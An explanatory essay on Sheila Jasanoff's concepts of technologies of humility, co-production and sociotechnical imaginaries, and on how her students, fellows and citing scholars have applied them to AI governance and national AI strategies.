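# Sheila Jasanoff's influence on critical AI studies and AI policy scholarship

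## Co-production, humility and sociotechnical imaginaries explained

Sheila Jasanoff (born 1944) is an Indian-American scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. She earned a doctorate in linguistics and then a law degree, practised environmental law in Boston for two years, and became founding chair of Cornell University's STS department. In 1998 she moved to Harvard, where she founded the Program on Science, Technology and Society and is Pforzheimer Professor. Her books cover expert committees, courts, and the regulation of chemicals and biotechnology. According to the podcast *Social Science Bites* (Social Science Space, 2022), she describes herself as a sociologist of knowledge and a constructivist, meaning roughly that she studies how people make knowledge rather than assuming they simply find it.

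Researchers who study artificial intelligence have borrowed three of Sheila Jasanoff's ideas in particular: technologies of humility, co-production and sociotechnical imaginaries. She developed them while studying other subjects, mostly toxic chemicals, the environment and nuclear reactors.

### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff opens *Technologies of Humility* (2003) with a list of failures that surprised the responsible experts, including the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident, "mad cow disease" and the hole in the ozone layer. Governments did have methods for anticipating harm, such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate models, which she calls "technologies of hubris".

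She criticises these methods, without calling them useless, for concentrating on what analysts already know how to measure. Well-defined, short-term risks then draw attention away from vague, long-term ones, and a study can look complete merely because it is rigorous. Using these methods also settles political questions before anyone has debated them, because experts must decide what counts as a harm and what falls outside the analysis. Once those judgements are part of an "objective" method, people who do not know its technical language can hardly contest them. Experts also tend to refine the methods without questioning their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept improving their tests while still assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After Bhopal, where gas from a US-designed factory killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting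 and risk communication, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a technology moves between very different industrial cultures.

More public participation looks like the obvious cure. Jasanoff wants it as standard procedure but doubts that it is enough. In 1998 the US senator Richard Shelby attached to a spending bill a clause that opened publicly funded research data to the public; his immediate target was a Harvard study behind a strict limit on fine particles in the air. Openness of that kind can simply give each side material for attacking the other's science. A hearing held strictly in the terms of risk assessment has a different defect, since participants have no way to raise an objection to the project itself. So she proposes four subjects that participants should discuss, each with a question for the regulator:

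- Framing: what is the purpose? A testing policy designed around single chemicals cannot produce knowledge about mixtures, however well the laboratories carry it out. The regulator has to examine how officials have defined the problem, and be ready to redefine it.

- Vulnerability: who will be hurt? Risk analysts sort people into groups by physical and biological markers, such as children or the "maximally exposed". That leaves out history, place and social ties, which affect how well a person withstands harm. Jasanoff wants the people at risk to take part in the analysis.

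- Distribution: who benefits? Governments often hand this to ethics committees, which in her view frequently serve to reassure the public at the end of the process. She would raise it at the start of research and development.

- Learning: how can we know? Theorists of institutional learning, Jasanoff writes, have tended to assume that a failure has a correct lesson and that the only issue is whether officials will accept it. But the causes may look different to those in power and to those on the margins, and she would have societies compare rival explanations.

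Jasanoff uses "technologies" to mean methods, or "institutionalized habits of thought", for dealing with what experts do not know. She intends them to complement prediction, not replace it. She calls the four points "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force", and acknowledges that they may prove too weak to change institutions. The paper contains no case of a regulator who asked about all four and decided differently as a result.

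### Co-production

A year later, Jasanoff set out the more general claim behind her work in the opening chapters of *States of Knowledge*, an edited volume of historical and contemporary case studies. She defines co-production as the proposition that "the ways in which we know and represent the world" are inseparable from the ways in which people choose to live in it (Jasanoff, 2004). Knowledge depends on social supports such as laboratories, conventions and trusted institutions, and a society cannot function without knowledge. She credits the French scholar Bruno Latour with formally introducing the term in 1993.

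Clark Miller's chapter on climate illustrates the claim. Scientists and officials once treated climate as the sum of many local weather problems. When they began to treat it as a single global system, they had a reason to build global institutions with both scientific and political authority, and they needed such institutions to produce knowledge on that scale. In Miller's account, the science and the politics developed together.

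Jasanoff disagrees with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. She notes that presidents and prime ministers all reacted to Dolly, the cloned sheep, but liberal democracies placed cloning in quite different moral and legal frames. She argues that legal and political institutions lead investment in science as often as they follow it.

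Jasanoff is just as wary of social determinism, which explains scientific claims as the product of interests or power. She argues that the popular phrase "social construction" treats society as the cause and leaves society itself unexplained. In a co-production analysis, analysts scrutinize society as closely as science. For example, an analyst who says that a controversy ended because industry's interests prevailed must still explain how industry came to see its interests that way, and knowledge may well be part of the answer.

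Jasanoff names four things through which co-production commonly works: the making of identities, institutions, discourses and representations. The book has cases of each. French muscular dystrophy patients made their genetic disease part of their identity, and on that basis acted as partners in research as well as its subjects. At one institution, the Imperial Department of Agriculture for the West Indies, founded in 1898, colonial science and colonial policy each justified the other. The discourse about the African elephant changed in international negotiations, from "endangered" to "manageable". Charis Thompson argues that this shift accompanied the emergence of a pan-African identity that could support managing the animals in many places, rather than coming from a scientific finding about elephant biology. Representations are the models, images and measures that stand for something in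 the world. John Carson's chapter on intelligence testing argues that France and the United States measured intelligence differently because they understood equality differently.

Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complicated events, and denies that it is a full theory with lawlike predictions. It "begs for illustration rather than proof". As a result, no single case could refute it. A co-productionist study has to justify itself by explaining something that a one-way account leaves out.

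Co-production also has a second, unrelated meaning, common in environmental research, in which scientists and stakeholders design a study together. In an interview with Future Earth, *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Jasanoff distinguished the two, saying that hers has more to do with what things are and how they ought to be. A paper on "co-producing" an AI system with its users may therefore have no connection to her work.

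### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Co-production is the idea that knowledge and social order form together, but it does not explain why one arrangement wins over others that people might have built. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, offers imaginaries to help explain why some visions of scientific and social order attract support while their rivals lose out.

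The idea has older roots. Benedict Anderson, a scholar of nationalism, had described nations as imagined communities, whose members think of themselves as one people although most of them never meet. The philosopher Charles Taylor wrote of social imaginaries, the shared and largely unspoken pictures of collective life that make common practices possible. For instance, people vote partly because they imagine themselves as members of a public that governs itself. Jasanoff and her co-author Sang-Hyun Kim took from this literature the view of imagination as "an organized field of social practices", a phrase the STEPS Centre quotes from their work. They added a focus on technology. The BSLS review of *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, eds, Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017) relays Jasanoff's complaint that theorists of nations and worldviews had paid remarkably little attention to science, machines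 and infrastructure.

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are reflected in how a country designs and carries out its own scientific or technological projects. The nation was part of both the definition and the research design. In their proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling planned to compare the United States, South Korea and Germany. *Containing the Atom*, the article that introduced the concept, compares the first two.

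The United States and South Korea both built nuclear power stations, and leaders in both countries tied nuclear power to the nation's future. Jasanoff and Kim find that they imagined it very differently. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and its governing idea was containment. South Korea's was "atoms for development". The state imported the technology and built it into its own scientific and political practices, as a means for a poor country to become a strong one. President Park Chung Hee's authoritarian constitution of 1972 included an article on promoting science and technology for the national economy.

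The difference between the two imaginaries is visible in the law on nuclear accidents. By the early 2000s, American rules required $300 million of insurance for each site, within a total of about $10 billion. South Korea's maximum liability was 3 billion won, or $6.2 million, in 1975, and even after an increase to 50 billion won in 2001 it remained far below the American figures. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two imaginaries also underlay different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of anti-nuclear movements. When a plan emerged to supply South Korean-designed reactors to North Korea, many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with those who did, welcomed it. This could mean that the developmental vision influenced even its opponents, though they also hoped that the reactors would ease tension between North and South.

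Jasanoff and Kim make a good case that the same technology can carry different national meanings, and that these show up in law and policy. Their comparison is less able to separate the imaginary from other causes. South Korea was under authoritarian rule for much of the period, and an authoritarian government can build reactors without a shared vision. Jasanoff and Kim do cite historians who found spontaneous consent from below under Park. But they leave mass media and popular culture outside the article's scope while calling them critically important, and these are among the places to look for what ordinary people imagined.

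### From nations to companies

The 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, which Jasanoff and Kim edited, redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared understandings of a social order that advances in science and technology can bring about, and that supports those advances in return. The new definition no longer mentions the nation. It adds that the futures are desirable, that institutions stabilise the vision and that people perform it in public. Jasanoff now allowed that corporations, social movements and professional societies could have imaginaries too, and one chapter deals with the agribusiness company Syngenta.

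Under the 2009 wording, an AI company's vision of the future counted only to the extent that it appeared in a national project, such as a government's national AI strategy. Since 2015, researchers have been able to study the company's own imaginary. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* lists IBM and Apple among the institutions that have one.

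Even under the wider definition, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when it "comes to be communally adopted", a rule of Jasanoff's that Bacchi (2022) quotes in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections*. A chief executive's essay about a world transformed by AI does not qualify by itself, however many people read it. A researcher would need to show that others share the vision and that it has taken a durable form, such as budgets, hiring, contracts or law. Stephen Hilgartner, an STS scholar at Cornell, uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small group promotes but that is not yet widely shared. Much of what AI companies publish about the future may fit this description.

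Jasanoff also described how a vision becomes established, in four phases that Carrigan (2021) lists in *The voyages of concepts* as origins, embedding, resistance and extension. The book's example is Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and imperialist in southern Africa. The vision originates as one man's idea of progress under British rule. Embedding gives the idea material and institutional form. *Dreaming Ideas into the World*, an essay from TORCH, Oxford's humanities centre, lists what that took: engineering to make the mines more productive, railways to bring in labour, compounds that separated black workers from white, and racially discriminatory policy to sustain the system. Resistance occurs when the new vision conflicts with existing ways of life or rival visions, as when South Koreans protested against nuclear waste sites. In extension, the vision spreads to other places and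 outlasts its originators. Embedding leaves the most evidence of the four phases and also makes a vision hard to abandon, a condition scholars of technology call lock-in.

### How the ideas fit together

Imaginaries are one way co-production happens, and the Harvard programme calls them "instruments of co-production". In the nuclear case, an analyst of co-production would trace how American knowledge of reactor safety and the state's role as regulator took shape together. The imaginary of containment helps explain why they developed differently than in South Korea.

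Humility differs from the other two concepts because it is a recommendation. A scholar can describe a co-produced order fully without judging whether it is good, whereas Jasanoff's four questions from 2003 set out what regulators should do. The distinction is not absolute, since Jasanoff also says that co-production helps critics find power where social theorists seldom look, such as in climate models and the composition of expert committees. But it matters for judging work on AI. A scholar who reads a national AI strategy as an imaginary makes a claim about the world that documents and interviews can support or undermine, while a call for humility in regulating AI is advice, which should be judged by whether regulators who follow it do better.

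## Her students, the Harvard network and the spread to AI research

Jasanoff's ideas reached AI research by two routes. Some AI researchers studied under her, held a fellowship in her Harvard programme or wrote papers with her. Others have no known tie to her and took the concepts from her publications. A fellowship or a citation alone is weak evidence of influence, because a former fellow may now do unrelated work and an author may cite *Dreamscapes of Modernity* once in an introduction without using its ideas.

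### The Harvard programme and its network

Each year the Program on Science, Technology and Society (STS) at the Harvard Kennedy School awards a small number of fellowships, some with stipends, for research and advanced training in STS. Its *Past Fellows* page lists lawyers, physicists, anthropologists and geographers. Many were doctoral candidates at other universities who visited for a term or a year, so being a Harvard fellow usually means having a looser tie to Jasanoff than being her student.

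The first three graduates of the Kennedy School's PhD track in science, technology and policy studies defended their dissertations in 2025, according to the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025). One of them, Nicole West Bassoff, compared how American cities and their citizens promoted imaginaries of digital democracy during the 2010s. Krystian Łukasik, a visiting fellow from the University of Warsaw, has a Polish grant to study how dominant and alternative imaginaries shape Poland's digital policy.

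Jasanoff also formed the Science and Democracy Network, which began in Berlin in 2002. At its annual workshop, normally held at the Kennedy School, senior scholars criticise younger scholars' papers in detail. The 2025 meeting, the 24th, drew more than 60 people. The network also aims to influence policy. The Harvard STS Program's *Science and Democracy Network* page reports that members have served on European Union ethics advisory bodies and filed a brief with the World Trade Organization in a dispute over genetically modified food.

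People who never visited Harvard could learn from the programme's online guide to sociotechnical imaginaries, which sets the concept in a wider literature, advises on method and supplies sample primary material. Its page on *Imaginaries Work at Other Institutions* lists five universities where scholars took up the idea early, among them Lancaster, Vienna and ETH Zurich. The Vienna group studied how Austria came to imagine itself as a country that keeps out certain technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food. On this reading, a nation can have an imaginary of refusal, a possibility that matters for AI too. But the Vienna projects dealt mainly with biomedicine, the life sciences and materials, and AI came later.

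### Former students and fellows who work on AI

Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, completed her doctorate at Cornell in 2003 under Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner. Her dissertation compared the development of genetic testing for breast cancer in the United States and Britain. She later served on the governing council of the Science and Democracy Network.

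At Michigan, Parthasarathy leads the Technology Assessment Project, which uses case studies of comparable technologies to anticipate a new technology's social and ethical effects, including its effects on equality. The project has examined facial recognition, with a 2020 report on its use in schools, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its method resembles technologies of humility, since both involve considering early on who might lose from a technology. Parthasarathy's training makes Jasanoff's influence likely, but it doesn't show that the method depends on the 2003 paper, because someone who had never read Jasanoff could have good reasons to work this way.

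The link is much firmer for Kasper Schiølin, a philosopher and STS scholar at Aarhus University in Denmark. He was a fellow at Jasanoff's programme from 2016 to 2020, according to Aarhus University's *Kasper Hedegård Schiølin* page, though he was never her doctoral student. There he began studying the "fourth industrial revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for a coming transformation by AI and related technologies. His 2020 article on Denmark treats that revolution as a sociotechnical imaginary and introduces the term "future essentialism" for talk that makes one future seem inevitable and its rivals obsolete.

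Schiølin then turned to AI policy. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Understanding the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a grant of about 1.2 million Danish kroner for comparing AI initiatives in Denmark, the United States, China, international organisations and the technology industry. He planned to read policy documents, do fieldwork and follow media coverage to see how the public received the strategies. Following the coverage would fill a gap in Jasanoff and Kim's nuclear study, which had left out the mass media. The proposal sets out to examine how AI "has become" a globally held and institutionally stabilised vision, but a study of imaginaries ought to establish that this has happened rather than assume it. Since January 2025 Schiølin has also led a project called "Imaginaries of Existential Risks".

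Margarita Boenig-Liptsin, now an assistant professor at ETH Zürich, trained with Jasanoff while earning a Harvard doctorate in the history of science, and then worked with her as a postdoctoral fellow. She mostly studies data and computing, including AI. The Paris Institute for Advanced Study's *Margarita Boenig-Lipstin* page lists her 2022 article proposing "a co-productionist framework of ethics" for a world full of data. She has also co-written an account of the Ethos Lifecycle, a tool that helps data scientists notice ethical problems in a project. According to ETH Zürich's *Margarita Boenig-Liptsin* page, the tool directs attention to the researcher's own social position, power, the sociotechnical system around the data, and the narratives people tell about it. She and her co-authors credit feminist theory and critical race theory alongside STS, so Jasanoff is at most one source among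 several.

Sebastian Pfotenhauer of the Technical University of Munich is a former fellow and a co-author of Jasanoff's. In 2017 they published a comparison of how three political cultures adopted the "MIT model" of innovation. In December 2025 he hosted a workshop on what happens when regions in Europe and the global South try to copy Silicon Valley. The participants treated Silicon Valley as a travelling imaginary that has grown darker with the rise of the "tech right" in the United States. They also planned to explore what AI means for constitutional government. This line of work began with innovation policy and has only fairly recently included AI.

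Ruha Benjamin of Princeton is probably the most widely read of the former fellows in critical AI studies. Her 2019 book *Race After Technology* argues that automated systems can reproduce racial discrimination while appearing neutral. But she earned her doctorate at Berkeley, held another postdoctoral fellowship at UCLA, and draws heavily on scholarship about race. Her time at Harvard is not enough to show that the book resulted from Jasanoff's teaching, which would require evidence from the book's argument.

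Not all fellows with careers in AI became critics of it. Christopher Kirchhoff, a fellow from 2005 to 2008, recently joined Scale AI as head of applied AI strategy and global security.

### Jasanoff on AI

Jasanoff has applied her own concepts to AI, most fully in *Science and Technology for Humanity* (Jasanoff, McGonigle and Stevens 2021), an essay written to introduce a new institute at Nanyang Technological University. Her two co-authors were then working in Singapore, and one of them, Ian McGonigle, had been a fellow at Harvard in 2013–14. The essay discusses the fourth industrial revolution and cites Schiølin's article, which had grown out of Jasanoff's own programme, for the point that talk about this revolution treats technology as active and people as passive recipients.

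The essay's best example is a discussion at the institute's launch in 2019. Participants kept asking which skills graduates would need, which would become redundant, and how universities should adapt. Jasanoff and colleagues object that these questions take the future job market as given, so that people can only prepare for it. They ask instead which kinds of work a society wants to keep. If a machine could weave silk, cut hair or write detective stories as well as a professional and more cheaply, would we want to eliminate those human activities? Machine-written detective stories were close to hypothetical in 2021 but no longer are, so the question has become practical.

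Jasanoff and colleagues also argue that people picture the coming revolution through a simplified memory of the first. In the familiar story, steam power replaced hand labour, the Luddites resisted foolishly, and everyone gained in the end. That story leaves out the growth of cities, modern banking and the discipline of factory work. It also leaves out environmental damage and the experience of India, where farmers had to sell cotton below market prices and buyers then paid inflated prices for the finished cloth. Someone who remembers the first revolution as a triumph of machines will tend to see opposition to AI as doomed and AI's harms as temporary.

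This historical argument is useful because it explains why a particular vision of AI seems so natural. The essay is weaker on what follows from this. It insists that "we" choose which technologies to adopt, through voting, buying and investing, and acknowledges only briefly that economic or social position may leave people with little choice. A hairdresser competing with a cheaper machine can't do much with the advice that impacts are never inexorable. The 2015 definition also requires a vision to be widely held and stabilised by institutions, but the essay presents no new evidence of either, so it is better read as a research agenda than as a finding about AI.

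Her later statements are less specific. In November 2018 she had already moderated a lecture at Harvard on "The Limits of Ethical A.I." by Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In 2022 she won the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for the humanities, social sciences and law. In 2023 she gave a keynote for the prize's South African events, listed on her *Media* page as "Constitutions 2.0: Self, Sovereignty, and Scale in the Age of AI". The wording recalls her earlier work on "bioconstitutionalism", the idea that when biology changes what counts as human life, it also changes what states owe to the people in their care.

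In an August 2026 interview, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (Farrar, 2026), Jasanoff offered seven questions for judging expertise. Four are about the experts and their claims: who set their questions, who claims to be an expert, on what authority, and with what evidence. The other three concern oversight, room for opposing views, and the procedure for settling disagreements. The answers should help people decide how far to leave a matter to specialists. A closed community of physicists may be enough to establish a new subatomic particle, but the public may want a larger say in how to prevent an infectious disease.

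Farrar's introduction mentions AI among the disputes that make such questions pressing, but the questions are general. They would fit an AI company's safety tests well. The first, for instance, would show whether the company itself had chosen which dangers to test for. But they cover less ground than the four questions of 2003. The seven address framing, through the setting of the experts' questions, but not who will be hurt or who benefits. A decision could have good answers to all of them and still place its burdens on people with little power.

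### Co-production and humility in AI governance research

The European Union presents ethics as its distinctive strength in AI, while the United States and China lead in the technology. In *Toward an 'Ever Closer Union'*, Frahm and Schiølin (2023) use co-production to explain what the EU gains from this besides rules for AI. They study the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an expert committee that grew out of a biotechnology advisory group the EU set up in 1991.

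They mainly use Jasanoff's term "ontological surgery", which refers to official decisions about what kind of thing something is, made before anyone decides how to treat it. Her example is the Warnock Committee, which advised Britain on embryo research in the 1980s and drew a line at fourteen days of development. Before that point the embryo had almost no legal protection against experiments, and after it the embryo counted as an early form of human life with moral claims. The committee could have classified embryos differently, and Germany and the United States settled the matter in other ways.

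Frahm and Schiølin argue that the European ethics group did something similar with AI. In a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems, it separated humans cleanly from machines, partly by settling what "autonomy" can mean. If a machine is clearly not a person, people can control it and the EU can govern it. By speaking for "European values" on AI, EU bodies also claim authority over ethics, which treaties left mostly to national governments. This helps the EU with an old difficulty, since its attempts at deeper political union, including the proposed constitution of the early 2000s, have repeatedly failed. Frahm and Schiølin conclude that experts were defining AI and building a European political order in the same documents.

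This is co-production in the full sense, and the concept helps explain the case. The simpler explanation is that the EU wants an advantage over its competitors, which accounts for the slogans about trustworthy AI but not for the effort the committee put into distinguishing humans from machines. The article is less convincing about effects. The ethics group can't make law, and a close reading of its statement can't show that governments or citizens accepted more EU authority as a result. Frahm and Schiølin describe their material as first observations from a longer project.

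It is hard to find AI governance papers from 2025 or 2026 that use co-production this thoroughly, or papers that put Jasanoff's four humility questions to an AI regulator. Recent authors seem to prefer the concept of imaginaries, as in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which warns against letting deterministic visions of AI risk guide regulation.

It is also unclear whether any official AI body relies on her work. Frahm and Schiølin analyze the EU's ethics group, but this doesn't show that its members had Jasanoff in mind. She does have personal links to government. Celina Ramjoué, a visiting fellow in 2003–04, later became deputy head of a data policy unit at the European Commission. In *Troubling translation* (2025), Oduro, Marwick and colleagues examined two efforts to bring social research into AI policy, including the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. They found that simplifying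 research for officials is not enough, and that relationships between researchers and policymakers matter a great deal. They studied sociotechnical research in general, but if their finding applies to Jasanoff's work, her former fellows in government would be a plausible channel for her ideas. That would not establish that her ideas changed any rule or guideline.

### Spread through citation

The best count of the second route covers only imaginaries, not co-production or humility. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) searched two databases for publications citing Jasanoff and Kim's 2009 article or their 2015 book, and found 1,823 as of December 2021. They kept only English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals. Of these, 177 mentioned Jasanoff or sociotechnical imaginaries in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and another 435 used related terms there,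 such as "visions" or "imagined futures".

Of these 612 articles, Hendriks and colleagues kept the 306 that used the concept to interpret a case or develop a further idea. They dropped those that only mentioned or summarised it.

Many of the 1,823 citing publications dropped out because of their format or language, and a book chapter may depend on imaginaries as much as an article does. The final count of 306 therefore doesn't mean that only one in six really uses the concept. The later cut from 612 to 306 is more informative because it was a judgement about use. It suggests that a large share of citing articles focus mainly on something else. Hendriks and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because an article can engage seriously with the future through another theory. But they worry that applying the concept repeatedly without much thought about it could disconnect it from its origins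 in co-production.

The 306 articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which published only one. The concept had spread beyond STS to fields including education, geography, media studies and the medical humanities. Energy was the most common topic, and the most studied energy source was nuclear power, the subject of the article that introduced the concept. A smaller group of articles dealt with data, AI, digitalisation and the internet. Some of these traced how technology entrepreneurs' visions of digital education reached schools, and others examined "smart cities". Fewer articles dealt with race; Hendriks and colleagues cite a 2016 article by Ruha Benjamin as an example.

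Benjamin's presence in the corpus shows that the two routes overlap. A citation count can't distinguish former fellows from scholars who have no personal tie to Jasanoff. One of the three reviewers, Pierre Delvenne of the University of Liège, spoke at the Science and Democracy Network's 2025 meeting.

The search's end date is a larger problem for AI, because it fell almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the AI literature that uses imaginaries appeared afterwards. The search also excluded conference papers, though researchers on AI ethics often publish at conferences. A repeat under the same rules would miss *The Stories We Govern By*, which came out in conference proceedings. The size of the AI cluster in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to its size now. Bareis and Katzenbach's "Talking AI into Being", a study of national AI strategies, is the leading example of AI research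 that took up the concept of imaginaries through reading.

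## How researchers read AI policy through sociotechnical imaginaries

By the late 2010s many governments had published national AI strategies, and analysts had begun comparing which countries were most "ready" or "competitive". In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) instead asked what futures governments promised in these documents, and how a vague promise comes to look like the only option. Jascha Bareis worked on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Christian Katzenbach was a professor of media and communication at the University of Bremen.

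### Fourteen documents from four governments

They compared China, the United States, France and Germany, which all have leading AI companies and influence beyond their borders. From each country they took every document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled and published as an AI strategy, if it contained at least some policy measures. They made one exception, adding a June 2021 announcement of an American research task force to include the new Biden administration. This gave them 14 documents, five American and three from each of the other countries.

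The collection mixes national AI strategies, such as China's Next Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and Germany's strategy of 2018, with a speech by President Macron, a web page, a summary of a White House meeting with industry, and the US National Defense Strategy, which covers defence in general. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the different formats reflect different political cultures. But a presidential speech tends to use grander language than a white paper on technical standards, so some of the contrasts between countries may be due to the type of text.

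They first read all the documents, regardless of country, and noted the main themes in how governments described AI's present and future. Then they grouped these themes into building blocks that appeared in every country: inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership. Finally, they worked out how the blocks form a story that leads to each country's own vision. They paid more attention to the structure of the argument than to the policies and budgets, and did not count how often a theme occurred.

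### The story the strategies share

Governments first present AI as inevitable. The Chinese government writes that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Leaders support this claim in two ways that ought to conflict. Some present AI as a break with the past. Others present it as the latest in a line of national triumphs, as when the White House technology official Michael Kratsios recalled American oil and American medicine before turning to machine learning. Both accounts describe AI as arriving by itself, so that people can only adapt to it.

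AI then becomes necessary because other countries are competing for it. In its High-Tech Strategy, the German government warns that "in this phase of digitalisation the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense links failure to adopt AI to weaker alliances, lost markets and a lower standard of living. Hesitating over AI looks reckless once leaders have tied technology to prosperity and prosperity to society's survival.

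Governments then argue that nobody knows quite what AI will bring, so their countries need leadership. Macron told his audience that "you can count on me" to build the renaissance Europe needs, and the Chinese government called for stronger organisational leadership to carry out its plan. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this fits badly with the earlier claim that AI is unstoppable, which would leave leaders little to decide. They explain the inconsistency as politically useful, because presenting AI as inevitable discourages people from asking whether to adopt it at all, while uncertainty gives politicians a reason to step in and ask for support.

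This is the article's best finding, because governments with very different politics told much the same story within about four years. Some of the similarity may be imitation. The Chinese government, for example, justified its plan partly by noting that the major developed countries were already making AI a national strategy.

### Four national visions

The futures that the governments promise differ much more than the story that leads to them:

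- Germany: AI will strengthen manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and will also serve security, sustainability and each citizen's self-determination. Bareis and Katzenbach connect these values to the German constitution but find the goals vague.

- France: AI is a public good that should help detect diseases early, bring care to areas short of doctors and make city transport emission-free. Macron invoked Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control.

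- United States: AI grows out of free enterprise and national greatness. It will "empower the American worker" if the government removes barriers to innovation.

- China: AI is a means of keeping social order. The 2017 plan describes systems that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain stability.

The contrasts are plausible, but each rests on a handful of passages. The article's account of the American vision, for instance, uses nothing from the two American defence documents, which might have made that vision look more like China's, with its concern for security. Four of the five American documents also come from the first Trump administration, and none comes from Obama's last year in office. The article acknowledges that the American position changed with the 2016 election, so some of what it calls the American imaginary may be one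 government's programme. The only evidence of continuity under Biden is the task force announcement, which again ties prosperity to technological leadership.

### From funding to lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that national AI strategies help bring about the futures they describe. Governments back the strategies by funding research, supporting businesses and writing rules. Projects, infrastructure and organisations then grow up around the vision, which makes changing course more expensive. Leaders also come under pressure because their reputations suffer if the results they promised do not arrive. Officials and engineers come to feel obliged to deliver what was at first only one option.

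The argument is more cautious in the body of the article than in the abstract. The abstract attributes a "performative lock-in function" to the strategies, whereas the later discussion describes path dependency that "might even lead to lock-in" and notes possible obstacles such as public resistance, patent disputes and the fall of a government.

The argument depends on funding, which the method leaves aside. The article gives no budgets and does not follow any programme to see whether it became too costly to abandon. To show lock-in, a researcher would have to trace spending through at least one change of government and find projects that survived because of earlier commitments. Later American policy offers mixed evidence. As *The Stories We Govern By* recounts, Biden's 2023 executive order tied regulatory duties to the computing power used in training a model, while an order from the second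 Trump administration in 2025 treated regulation as a possible obstacle to American leadership. The approach to regulation changed quickly, but the aim of leading the world in AI survived both changes of president, though a popular aim can survive without lock-in.

### What the article takes from Jasanoff

Bareis and Katzenbach draw on Jasanoff to justify studying governments, whereas earlier research on talk about AI had dealt mostly with the media, industry and fiction. They cite her and Kim for the point that lasting imaginaries go together with "active exercises of state power", such as choosing priorities and allocating funds. They also follow her in comparing countries and in treating differences in technology policy as expressions of different ideas of a good society.

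Much of the rest of this analysis draws on authors other than Jasanoff. Vincent Mosco, a scholar of communication, wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". He also argued that myths hide politics by denying history, and researchers use this argument to interpret the portrayal of AI as a radical break. The idea of the "technological sublime" comes from the historians Leo Marx and David Nye. It describes the awe that people once felt before mountains and storms and later transferred to railways and other feats of engineering, and it helps explain the grand language and sense of human passivity in AI policy. The account of promises as performative and the related lock-in argument come from the sociology of expectations.

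Bareis and Katzenbach's article relies on Jasanoff's work for only part of its argument. Without her ideas, the comparison of national visions would lose its purpose, but the shared story and the lock-in argument would survive almost intact. The article's use of co-production is also limited. Bareis and Katzenbach write that governments "coproduce" AI futures, but they mostly describe how political talk and money influence technology. In their study of the EU ethics group, by contrast, Frahm and Schiølin also examine how defining AI helped to build a political order.

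Reading the texts can establish that four governments used similar rhetoric to promote different values, but not that citizens shared these visions, as the definition of an imaginary requires, or whether the promises were exaggerated. The article calls recent advances in AI "severely hyped", but this is a judgement about the technology, and the Chinese government's prediction of profound change looks much less like hype now than it did in 2021.

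Bareis has since become less satisfied with the concept. In his dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), which includes the 2021 article, he argues that words like "imaginary" and "vision" do not adequately describe how states use the future. He wants to add a concept of hype, meaning bold claims that actors make opportunistically to win attention and narrow the alternatives. In one of his examples, from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, the German delegation proposed that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can learn and develop self-awareness, a test that no existing weapon would meet. Bareis thinks such confusions come partly from a poor understanding of AI and partly from states' strategic interests. Readers can't tell which of the two was at work from the wording of a definition or a national AI strategy.

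### Many voices instead of one state

Katzenbach had already helped to weaken the link between imaginaries and the state in *We are on a mission*, a special issue of *New Media & Society* from early 2021. In it, Mager and Katzenbach keep the core of Jasanoff's definition but describe imaginaries as "multiple, contested, and commodified", where "commodified" means that a vision also serves as something to sell. They reject the idea of a single vision that the state carries out. For a researcher, this makes a government's strategy one vision among several, and the others have to be found elsewhere.

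Researchers can identify sociotechnical imaginaries by interviewing people. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, build on a framework that Richter and Katzenbach published with Mike Schäfer in 2023 for studying how stakeholders compete over the future of AI. They interviewed 40 experts from industry, government, academia, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, then coded who promoted each vision, what kind of AI it involved and how desirable it seemed. They found talk of an AI race and a fear of falling behind in all three countries, but also disagreement within each. In Germany, government bodies and NGOs hoped that good regulation would secure the country's independence in AI, while industry wanted more cooperation and more flexible rules.

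The Chinese interviews are a useful check on the 2021 article. Some experts repeated the official view, for instance that facial recognition reduces crime. But others doubted that China could make its own advanced chips, or complained that state support favours large companies over small, inventive teams. Neither concern appears in the government's strategy. The check is incomplete, however, because Richter and colleagues interviewed no journalists or NGOs in China, and interviews with experts in any country do not show what the general public thinks.

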